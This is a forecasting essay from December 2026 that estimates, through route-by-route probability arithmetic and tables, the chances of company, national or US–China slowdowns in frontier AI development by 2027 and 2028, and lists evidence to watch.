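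The AI Futures Project explicitly assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its forecast. On that assumption, all of its forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, defined roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. But these forecasters are also much more optimistic about AI's abilities than most people on Metaculus, so the difference between the two groups' forecasts would mostly reflect that disagreement.

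Pethokoukis doubted that either government or companies would slow AI development. No American law has slowed training so far, but Anthropic postponed a pretraining run without any law requiring it. His five reasons are therefore mainly reasons to doubt that there will be a binding national limit or an agreement with China.

### Estimating one route

A slowdown imposed by governments or several companies needs at least three things to happen. Something has to make the people in charge want restraint, they have to agree on a restriction, and the restriction has to take effect before the deadline. The chance of the whole route is

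$$P = P(\text{trigger}) \times P(\text{agreement, given a trigger}) \times P(\text{action in time, given agreement}).$$

As an illustration, a sceptic might give the three steps probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.03, or 3 percent. An optimist might choose 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, which gives 24 percent. The optimist's number is at most two and a half times the sceptic's at any step, yet the results differ by a factor of eight. Two people who disagree this much should compare their numbers for each step before they argue about the total.

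In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, find three claims behind the July staff statement: AI companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be dangerous, and building the means to slow down is a good response. They think the case is strong enough for the government to start preparing, provided the preparations would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. A president or a company board would have to be much more convinced before ordering an actual slowdown.

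METR's November report on the speed-up at Anthropic is the best evidence so far for the first claim. The report alarmed many people who study AI risk. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, said in a personal capacity that there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this view an outlier even among people worried about such risks.

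Other readers found the report less persuasive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts imply. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted the evidence that mattered most. A trigger by the end of 2028 seems more likely than not.

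The second number is the probability of agreement once the trigger has occurred. Congress's present reluctance to restrict training is a poor guide to what it would do in the week after an AI-caused blackout. Agreement may also be unnecessary, since the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 without any new law.

A deadline at the end of 2028 leaves time for a law passed in 2027 to take effect, but most laws that need detailed new rules would miss the earlier deadline.

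Adding more steps to a forecast can make almost any outcome look very unlikely. If each step has a 70 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 34 percent with three steps and 12 percent with six. A forecaster should add a step only if it could realistically fail after all the earlier ones had succeeded.

### Combining several routes

Restraint could come through the companies, through Congress or through talks with China. If these routes were independent, with chances $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

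$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3).$$

With illustrative chances of 5, 10 and 10 percent, this gives about 23 percent.

But the routes are correlated. A disaster could frighten executives, legislators and both governments at once, while evidence that AI progress was levelling off would weaken the case for all three routes. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a major AI disaster before the deadline, and the routes' chances of success are 21, 42 and 42 percent after a disaster and 1, 2 and 2 percent without one. Their overall chances are still 5, 10 and 10 percent, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 23 to 19 percent because the routes tend to succeed together.

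The chance that all three succeed rises from 0.05 percent to about 0.7 percent. This matters because a large slowdown would probably need more than one kind of restraint. A law that held back American companies, for example, would slow the frontier for longer if China also agreed to a limit.

Success on one route can also make another less likely. If OpenAI and Anthropic adopted a shared waiting period, some legislators might decide that a law was no longer needed. At the extreme, if success on one route ruled out the others, the combined chance would be 25 percent, the sum of the three. If the weaker routes could succeed only when the strongest did, it would be 10 percent. Without knowing how the routes are connected, a forecaster can say only that the combined chance is between 10 and 25 percent.

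Shared causes make it harder to learn which actions work. Astral Codex Ten explains that a forecast of what will happen *if* some event occurs doesn't show what the event would *cause*. Suppose a law is more likely in futures with huge protests. The protests might help pass the law, or a deadly accident might cause both the protests and the law.

### The estimates

The ranges below are judgements made in December 2026, not published forecasts or the output of a model, and a well-informed person could defend a number somewhat outside them. Company delays have already occurred, so the table includes a stricter test, in which one leading developer postpones a major frontier training run by at least three months for safety reasons. A slowdown counts as measurable if it sets progress back by at least six months, or about 7 points on Epoch's index, because a smaller loss would be hard to distinguish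 from ordinary variation between models.

| Kind of slowdown | Before 1 January 2028 | By 31 December 2028 | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company delay of any length | Has happened | Has happened | None |
| Company delay of at least three months | 25–40% | 40–60% | A leading company will let a rival overtake it |
| Modest joint limit: OpenAI and Anthropic follow the same rule | 30–45% | 40–60% | Each keeps copying the other's voluntary rules |
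| Severe joint limit: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all lose at least six months | 2–5% | 5–12% | Google joins |
| Binding national limit: a US law or order that can delay frontier training | 10–25% | 15–35% | Trump accepts a power over training |
| A US government order that actually delays a frontier training run | 2–7% | 4–12% | Officials blame an emergency on training |
| International limit that includes the US and China | Under 1% | 1–5% | Both governments see the same danger at the same time |
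| Measurable slowdown of at least six months | 1–4% | 4–12% | Several leading developers slow down together |

Anthropic is already close to a long company delay. If it postponed pretraining from January to late February, the total delay would be about three months. Amodei has said the delay could continue past January if the safeguards aren't ready (Qatar Day, *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures*, 2026). In his November essay, he writes that the company would stop building AI if it came to believe nobody could build it safely.

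Competition is the main reason to doubt a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on the ECI in mid-November. So Anthropic may no longer have much of a lead, at least among released models, and its policy since February has been not to pause without a significant one. The estimate is still fairly high because it covers every leading developer and because incidents were so frequent in 2026.

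A modest joint limit would require only that OpenAI adopt a waiting period like Anthropic's, or that Anthropic adopt a safety case like the ones OpenAI writes before its larger RL runs. In the same essay, Amodei describes how good practices spread. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice won them over, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but OpenAI matched his promise on embedded evaluators within days.

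The 10 percent forecast on Metaculus is a reasonable starting point for a joint commitment by three companies in ordinary times. The estimate here should be much higher because the modest limit requires only two companies, and both have now publicly asked for common limits. The limit could also be as weak as a 14-day wait, which would barely slow progress at present.

A severe joint limit would hurt each company far more. The companies would need to trust each other for months, include a competitor that has not announced a pause, and find an arrangement that antitrust law allows. They would probably agree to such a limit only after a disaster or with the government's encouragement.

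**A binding national limit.** Congress has perhaps a 50 percent chance of passing a bill on frontier AI by the end of 2028. If it does, there is perhaps a 60 percent chance that the bill includes a power over training, and an 80 percent chance that such a bill becomes law, either because Trump doesn't veto it or because Congress overrides his veto. Multiplying these gives 24 percent. For the earlier deadline, the same three estimates are 35, 55 and 80 percent, which gives about 15 percent.

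The 60 percent is the most doubtful of these numbers. Audit requirements are easier to pass into law than limits, and a company that publicly asks for limits may privately lobby for weaker ones. Don't Worry About the Vase's *AI #191* describes the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker.

Opponents of a slowdown have little in common. Noahpinion's *Roundup #88* lists the Trump administration, investors, people who object to regulating technology on principle, China hawks and progressives who think AI is mostly hype. A concession that won over one group might do nothing for the others. For example, China hawks might accept a limit that also applied to China, but investors would still dislike it. But the roundup also expresses doubt that Trump can resist public opinion indefinitely.

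If officials gained the power to delay training, there might be a one in four chance that they would use it by the end of 2028. Multiplying that by the chance that they gain the power would give about a 6 percent chance of a delay by this route. The possibility of an emergency order under existing law adds a little more.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a danger serious enough for both leaders to consider an international limit, a 20 percent chance that they then agree on one, and a 40 percent chance that it takes effect by the end of 2028. Together, these give a 2.4 percent chance of a limit taking effect by then. The 5 to 20 percent estimate for Plan A is higher partly because that estimate has no deadline. Rodriguez and Cox stress that they are proposing Plan A, not predicting it.

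The estimate for a measurable slowdown starts with three assumed probabilities: 8 percent for a severe joint limit, 3 percent for a government order that holds back several companies, and 2.5 percent for an international limit. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 13 percent, but their overlap lowers it to perhaps 11 or 12 percent. Some of these restraints would not delay the frontier by six months, because companies they don't cover would catch up or researchers would make up the time by other means. Others would leave no clear evidence of their effect. If there is a 70 percent chance that a restraint works and that observers can trace its effect, the probability of a measurable slowdown is about 8 percent.

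The earlier deadline is much harder to meet. Losing 7 points during 2027 would require the frontier to advance at half speed for the whole year, and no restriction in force in December 2026 could cause that.

All these estimates count a slowdown even if it comes too late to prevent what people feared. Faster AI progress can make a slowdown more likely but less useful. For example, if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in mid-2027 and frightened governments into stopping all training in 2028, the forecast of a slowdown would prove correct, but the stop would come after the development that most campaigners wanted it to prevent.

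### Evidence to watch

In the next table, weak evidence multiplies or divides the odds of a slowdown by about 1.5, moderate evidence by 3 and strong evidence by 10. These strengths are judgements, like the estimates themselves. Starting from a 10 percent chance, weak evidence for a slowdown raises it to about 14 percent, moderate evidence to 25 percent and strong evidence to 53 percent. Evidence against a slowdown lowers it to about 7, 4 or 1 percent, respectively.

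| When | What to look for | Estimate it would change | Direction and strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Anthropic starts pretraining on schedule | Long company delay | Down, weak |
| January to February 2027 | Anthropic postpones it again, to late February or beyond | Long company delay | Up, to near certainty |
| First half of 2027 | OpenAI announces a waiting period | Modest joint limit | Up, strong |
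| First half of 2027 | Google DeepMind postpones a training run for safety | Severe joint limit; measurable slowdown | Up, moderate |
| By 30 June 2027 | A committee approves a bill with a power over training | Binding national limit | Up, moderate |
| December 2027 | Congress passes its defence bill without such a power, and no other bill is close | Binding national limit by the end of 2028 | Down, moderate |
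| Each US–China meeting | The two governments start testing verification tools together | International limit | Up, moderate |
| Each US–China meeting | They issue another general statement | International limit | Hardly any change |
| Quarterly results | Developers order more chips and training clusters | Measurable slowdown | Down, weak |
| Quarterly results | A leading developer cancels a training cluster and cites safety | Measurable slowdown | Up, moderate |
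| 1 July 2027 | The best ECI score is below 172 | Measurable slowdown | Up, moderate; strong if dated records show restraint |
| 1 July 2027 | The best ECI score is above 182 | Measurable slowdown | Down, weak |
| Summer 2028 | Both presidential nominees support limits on training | Binding national limit by the end of 2028 | Up, weak |

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) points out that the delay doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells. Customers therefore have no reason to complain until a rival has something better. A second postponement in January would hurt Anthropic's business more than the first, so it would be strong evidence that Anthropic means what it says. Starting on schedule would be only weak evidence of the opposite, since Amodei had named January all along.

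The day after Amodei's essay, Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether any other company would slow down too. Changed training dates and new rules on internal use would be much better evidence of that than model releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google its Hydrogen and Neon models, before the essay appeared, so those November releases can't show how either company responded. Their next releases won't show much either, because the companies may have finished training those models months earlier.

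**Signs of a trigger.** Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A formal announcement of this would only slightly raise the estimates for national and joint limits, because legislators and rival companies have already heard Anthropic's warning to investors, which Mowshowitz (2026) calls highly scary in *AI #193*. A second investigation, for instance at OpenAI, would raise them moderately if it found similar acceleration and the company published the evidence.

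Some warnings can be tested because they include dates. The six months in Christiano's warning end in May 2027. If no disaster has happened by then, that will be weak evidence against a trigger, since he warned only of a reasonable chance. A simple projection by Lifland and colleagues has the superhuman AI researcher arriving in July or September 2027. If companies still depend heavily on human researchers at the end of that year, Naam's view will be considerably more plausible, and the case for drastic restraint in 2028 will be weaker.

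The wording of bills in the new Congress will matter more than the number of sponsors. The estimate should rise if a new version of the FRONTIER Act still gives officials power over "development", and rise further if they could use that power before a catastrophe is imminent. If sponsors give up that power to win Republican votes, a frontier AI law becomes more likely but a binding limit becomes less likely, so the passage of such a law could be a reason to lower the estimate.

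**Talks with China.** If the trade truce lapses around 10 January 2027 and a tariff dispute interrupts the dialogue, the estimate would fall only slightly, because the talks are already so unlikely to produce a limit. Work on verification would raise the estimate more than a friendly summit would, since neither government could rely on an agreement it couldn't verify.

A short training pause would probably have little effect on an AI company's suppliers, although 24/7 Wall St. argues that they would be the first affected by any pause at Anthropic, however short. A company that stops training can use many of the same chips to serve customers, and it orders new ones long in advance. OpenAI's 11-day stop, for example, would not have justified cancelling a data centre. Orders could also fall because investors had lost patience, so a fall is evidence of restraint only if the company had already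 postponed training and given safety as its reason.

Epoch's trend line for the ECI reaches 170 at the start of 2027 and rises 14 points a year, so the best score should be about 177 on 1 July. The 90 percent interval for a new record-setting model extends roughly 5 points on either side of the trend, which gives the thresholds of 172 and 182. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the best score on 1 July would be about 184.

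A high score would make a measurable slowdown in 2027 less likely, but it could also frighten people into restraint in 2028, so the table lists it as weak evidence. A low score would need checking against companies' unreleased models, because public models alone might not show an acceleration. METR found that Anthropic's progress on the index has roughly doubled since October 2025, but the change is clear only when its unreleased models are included.

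Americans vote on 7 November 2028, but the new Congress meets on 3 January 2029 and the new president takes office on 20 January. The winners will have no formal power before either deadline, so only the campaign can affect these estimates. Barack Obama has urged Democrats to make AI safety one of their main issues, and Noahpinion reports that majorities in both parties now worry about existential risk from AI and think it is moving too fast. If the Republican nominee shared these concerns, Republicans in Congress would find it easier to vote for a limit while Trump was still president. But if both nominees promised to act in 2029, Congress would also have an excuse to wait, so their agreement would be only weak evidence for a limit by the end of 2028.

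The timing of **a deadly accident** can't be predicted, but one could change the estimate more than everything in the table. If an AI model caused many deaths, and investigators quickly traced them to a leading developer's training run, the odds of a US order to delay training might rise tenfold, which would raise the probability from 6 percent to about 39 percent. The effect would be much smaller if the cause remained uncertain, or if each government suspected the other of an attack.
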